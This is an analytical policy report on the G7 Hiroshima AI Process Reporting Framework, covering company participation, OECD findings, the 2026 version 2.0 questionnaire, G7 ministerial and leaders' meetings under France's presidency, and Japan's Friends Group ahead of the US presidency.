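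Twenty organisations had reported by June, and Bogen and colleagues count 24 by late November. The five that joined the earlier 19 were Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA of Japan, TELUS Digital of Canada and Milestone of Denmark. The twenty-fifth was Infosys, an Indian technology company. Slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dated 16 February 2026, list it as added since 2 December, so the total at the end of 2025 was either 24 or 25. The OECD now assigns all 25 reports to the "first round" and says its 2025 analysis covered them, but that analysis used only 20.

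The number of participating organisations grew slowly after the first deadline, by about six in nine months. The total was still 25 on 1 May 2026, and the list for that date from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications includes none from Britain, France or Italy. Meta and Mistral AI had helped design the questionnaire but had not answered it. Elon Musk's company xAI was also missing from the list.

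### What the OECD learned from them

The OECD published its analysis on 25 September. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, drew "preliminary insights" from 20 submissions, comparing what organisations wrote under each of the questionnaire's seven headings. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings:

- Many organisations use red-teaming and AI-assisted tools to test their systems. Larger technology firms look more at risks to society as a whole and have more advanced methods.
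- Developers of highly capable models set capability thresholds. If a model crosses one, the developer adds safeguards.
- Companies that serve consumers publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses mostly disclose information in contracts.
- Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but few outside the largest firms use technical tools such as watermarks.
- Organisations work with universities and governments more than with civil society.

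The finding on watermarks is probably the most useful, because the organisations admitted a gap in something recommended under Action 7 of the Code. The more flattering findings need more caution, because the organisations chose to take part, described themselves, and knew that the OECD would not verify their answers. The OECD also reports that investment in AI safety is "growing", but there was no earlier round to compare with, so this finding can only reflect what organisations said about themselves. Its claim that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception" goes well beyond what 20 volunteers can show.

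The reports were also hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that the 24 reports available by late November ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of someone else's system. A reader trying to learn which of two companies tests more thoroughly may find that they answered different questions.

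The participants wanted clearer guidance, a shared glossary, more structured answers and a questionnaire that the OECD would update every year. Most of these changes would make reports easier to compare. But the participants strongly opposed any ranking, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage others from reporting. That concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides it. Without outside judgement of quality, though, a careful report earns a company little more credit than a vague one. The OECD (2025) presented the results in language close to that of the Kananaskis summit. Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation, called transparency "key to building trust in artificial intelligence and accelerating its adoption".

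There is some evidence that filling in the form affected companies internally. Several told the OECD that it had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Company representatives gave more detail at a Tokyo event in November 2025, supported by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. NTT's representative said that more companies and institutional investors had contacted it about its AI governance. ABEJA's representative, who had handled AI governance there alone since 2020, said the questions had revealed things they had overlooked. KDDI's representative had used ChatGPT to draft answers, largely from information the company had already published, and then checked them with colleagues. This is an efficient way to answer 39 questions, but it also shows that a company can file a report without changing how it develops AI.

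## Did France keep the process going in 2026?

Under France's presidency, the OECD revised the Reporting Framework for the first time, and many French organisations that had not used the first version pledged to use the new one. The ministers praised the result. The leaders met the heads of the largest AI companies in Evian in June but assigned the new work on frontier AI to finance and cybersecurity officials. Much of the effort to keep the process going came from Japan, three years after its own presidency.

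### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May at a Tech7 event in Paris, the day before the G7's digital ministers met there. It had first tried a draft with organisations from seven countries. The form keeps its seven headings, but organisations now answer differently:

- Several questions combine boxes to tick with room for a description.
- Model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) can each concentrate on the questions that fit their role.
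- The questions now cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.
- Organisations can refer to tools in the OECD's online catalogue and add their own.

Most of this responds to the complaint that reports under the first version were hard to compare. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that readers can now see how many organisations report a practice as well as how they carry it out. In its 2025 analysis, the OECD mostly had to write that "many" or "few" organisations did something.

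Ticking a box is also easier than describing a practice, and the OECD still doesn't check whether the answer is true. At the launch, it didn't mention any role for the independent auditors that Bogen and colleagues had suggested.

The OECD said the revision also extends the framework "beyond large model developers to the broader ecosystem of AI developers and deployers", with a particular focus on small and medium-sized firms. This fits the G7's interest in adoption, and a simpler form helps firms without a compliance department. But the Code was meant for developers of the most advanced systems, and growth in small participants could hide a drop in the number of large ones. The OECD's launch announcement mentions no new questions on biological weapons or cyberattacks, two of the frontier risks that the first questionnaire left out.

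### The Code itself has not changed

Ministers promised in 2023 to treat the Code as a living document, but there is no sign that they have revised it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications keeps a list of the process's official documents, and it showed no successor to the 2023 Code by the end of 2025. In November 2026 the OECD still described a Code of 11 actions and linked to the original text. The G7 ministers did not propose a review in their May declaration, which does not mention the Code.

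The questionnaire, which is supposed to monitor how companies apply the Code, now lets a company report how it controls its AI agents. But no one has added an action to the Code that describes good control of agents.

### More than 50 pledges, 31 reports

At the launch, the OECD published a list of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report using version 2.0. About 15 of them had reported in the first round. Many of the newcomers are French, including Mistral AI, Capgemini, Criteo, the Paris transport operator RATP and the public research body CEA. No French organisation had filed a report by 1 May, so the French pledges are probably the clearest effect of France's presidency on the scheme. Cohere of Canada and Zalando of Germany also pledged.

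Fewer organisations submitted reports than had pledged to, at least at first. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September. Even if all of them came from organisations on the list, more than 20 of those that had pledged had still not reported. In the first round, there were more reports (19) than pledges (13). Reports did arrive faster than in 2025, however, when the OECD received 25 in the whole year.

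The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis, but it now accepts them until 15 January 2027. Slow filing is the likely reason, and a larger sample would make the analysis more useful. The extension also means that France will hand over the presidency before the OECD can finish its main assessment of version 2.0.

Google and Anthropic, which both reported in the first round, are not on the May list. NTT and Hitachi are also absent, as are Meta and xAI, which had not reported by May. A missing pledge doesn't necessarily mean a company has refused to report, because several organisations filed in 2025 without pledging first. The list also doesn't show whether Google or Anthropic has filed since. But their participation matters more than that of most newcomers. If either fails to update its report, readers will have only a 2025 account of how a leading developer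 manages risk, and the OECD could remove that company from the brand page under its rules.

### What the new reports contain

The OECD published its first detailed findings, which concern agents, on 1 December. *Governing agentic AI*, by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, reports that 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Some have a handful of internal research agents, while others have put agents into thousands of product releases.

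Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they cover agents when managing risks over a system's lifetime. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, data, memory, connections and surroundings. If a company gives an agent access to its email and customer records, the model might pass every test in a chat window and still send a customer's file to the wrong person. Testing only the model would miss this risk, which comes from the agent's access to email and records.

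Doing this well does not seem to depend on an organisation's size. One very small firm told the OECD that it checks which tools each system can reach and "what it could do without human action". The other 18 organisations may do something similar without reporting it, so the figure of eight counts only those that disclosed the practice. Readers still learn more than they could from the first round, and the gap is specific enough for a customer or regulator to ask about.

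Companies also wanted to know whether a report would save them work elsewhere. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the European Union's AI Act and the related code of practice for general-purpose models. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements, and that 58% of those align strongly or partially with them.

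The second percentage is a share of the first, so the questions with strong or partial alignment make up about 46% of the form, which is useful overlap but well short of equivalence. Ségerie and Salter describe a saving that runs mainly in one direction. A company that has already gathered evidence for the EU can reuse it in its Hiroshima report, but they don't suggest that filing the report would satisfy EU law. The overlap saves no work for a small Japanese or Canadian firm that does no business in Europe.

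### The ministers praise the framework

The G7 digital ministers adopted their declaration in Paris on 29 May 2026. They made secure AI the first of four priorities and acknowledged that criminals or other hostile actors might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The leaders had named none of these dangers at their 2025 summit in Kananaskis. But the ministers kept the 2025 wording, "secure, responsible and trustworthy", which omits the word "safe".

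They "commend" the revised Reporting Framework, recognise it as "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to risk assessment closer together, and credit it with "significantly broader private sector engagement". That credit was generous, because the launch had been only a day earlier and most of the broader engagement consisted of pledges.

Japan's government described the outcome a little more favourably still. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), the ministers recognised the Hiroshima AI Process as the important platform. In the declaration, the ministers describe the framework that way and merely "acknowledge" the process.

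The ministers set one new task related to the process, which was to start discussions during France's presidency on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. The OECD would take part, along with members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on testing AI. In Apulia, leaders had praised their AI institutes and the Reporting Framework without connecting them. The Paris task puts the people who test models in the same discussion as the people who collect companies' reports. However, it is easy to complete because it only requires starting discussions, and the ministers did not ask anyone to check the companies' reports.

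### The leaders turn to other channels

The leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). This showed the other members how quickly Washington could cut off technology they relied on.

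On the last day the leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, calls it the second formal summit session with business representatives in the group's history, after one with internet executives in Deauville in 2011. Twelve companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026).

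This was an unusually good opportunity for the process, because leaders had almost two hours with many of the people the Code was written for, and only four of the 12 companies (Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI and Salesforce) were on the May pledge list. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan brought up the Hiroshima AI Process as part of Japan's work on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", but the Japanese account does not mention anyone asking the companies to file reports.

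The company heads made other proposals. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States to shape international rules, while Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum. The lunch produced no binding commitments. Leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

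In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) adds that finance ministers and central bank governors would examine the opportunities and risks for the financial sector. The leaders gave these tasks to officials with relevant powers, which is more than they did for the Hiroshima process in 2025.

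Bitter also quotes the leaders' agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. That agreement would have been a natural place to mention the Reporting Framework, but neither the framework nor the process appears in the passages Bitter quotes. The process may appear elsewhere in the summit's texts, but it does not seem to have had any part in the main work on frontier AI that the leaders assigned.

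### France brings it back in October

On 20 October France reconvened the digital ministers, this time online, to follow up on AI security and the protection of minors. France issued a chair's statement on frontier AI. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement based on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

In the statement, France went further on risks than the ministers had in May. The risks included unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, as well as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. France also wrote that members need a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them.

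France presented all this as building on the Hiroshima AI Process and the May declaration. It proposed using existing work, with developers and independent experts taking part voluntarily, and named four sources:

- the international network on AI measurement and evaluation;
- standards bodies such as ISO-IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC;
- the OECD's working party on AI governance;
- the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework.

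The ministers also considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's response, including when a serious problem develops quickly. Four G7 groups already deal with parts of the subject: the digital working group, a cybersecurity working group, a group of financial cyber experts and a cyber group under the foreign ministers. Someone would need to connect them in an emergency. But the new group was only an option, mentioned in a chair's statement rather than an agreed text.

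春夏冬 sees the decision to rely on existing work as an advantage for Japan, since a new institution would have led to another contest over who designs and leads it. That seems right, but the framework's role is still modest. Organisations update their reports about once a year and choose what to disclose, so the reports could help officials learn how a developer usually handles incidents but would be of little use during one.

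Talk of safety was also growing elsewhere. On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opened by stating a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The G7 had dropped the word "safe" from its usual formula in 2025.

### Japan's Friends Group

Japan can keep the process going through the Friends Group, which it leads, whoever chairs the G7. The group grew from 49 countries and regions in May 2024 to 70 by August 2026, counting the European Union. A related Partners' Community of companies and other organisations grew from 16 founding members in February 2025 to 52 in October 2026. Its members include Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

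Joining requires little of a government, so attendance at meetings is a better test of interest. Japan held the second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records 190 participants. Thirty-four of the group's 66 members at the time took part, and nine countries sent someone at ministerial level. Japan was the only G7 country among the nine, which also included Malaysia, Cambodia, Norway and Peru.

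At the meeting, the OECD announced the pilot that led to version 2.0, and the World Bank announced an AI academy for developing countries. Members also agreed on an action plan for the following year. The table below draws on *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, a summary of the plan by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that names who would carry out each action.

| Action | Who would do it |
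|---|---|
| Workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the Reporting Framework | OECD, Japan's communications ministry, Thailand's foreign ministry |
| Seminars and online material on AI governance and transparency | Japan, Egypt and Singapore, with partners including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SaferAI |
| A study of how the framework fits with national rules | Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's media and technology regulator, Fayston Preparatory School |
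| Sharing examples of AI that addresses social problems | Japan's communications ministry, with partners including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Training and courses, especially for developing countries | World Bank, Japan's communications ministry and aid agency, Microsoft and others |

The plan is voluntary, but it names people to do the work and gives them about a year, which is more than most G7 texts on the process have done. Its weakness is that no G7 government apart from Japan's appears in the summary. The study of how the framework fits with national rules, which could matter a great deal to companies, depends on two governments and a school.

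Japan also promoted the process at each of the G7's three meetings. In May its state minister, Noriko Horiuchi, argued that more developing countries should join the Friends Group and more small firms should take part in the reporting. Takaichi raised the process in Evian. In October the communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, said the process should respond quickly to new risks, and offered to cooperate on risk assessment and information sharing.

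This persistence has not yet brought in many more Japanese companies. Seven of the 31 organisations that reported under version 2.0 are Japanese, the same number as among the first 19 in 2025. 春夏冬 points out that a larger Friends Group will not produce more reports by itself. A government can support the process even if no developer in its country answers the questionnaire.

### What passes to the United States

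The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. The ministers ended their May declaration by welcoming the US presidency and looking forward to "continued cooperation". They set no task for the process in 2027, whereas Japan's ministers had left Italy a work plan.

Some work will continue into the American presidency anyway. The OECD will accept reports for its next analysis until two weeks after the handover, and the Friends Group's action plan runs until about March. The G7 members would, however, have to agree to create the high-level group.

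The US government has hinted at its general approach. In September, ministers from the G20, a larger group of major economies, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and called on countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder innovation, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). A voluntary questionnaire is compatible with that position, but the Trump administration attacked vague codes of conduct in 2025, which suggests that US support for the Code may be harder to win.
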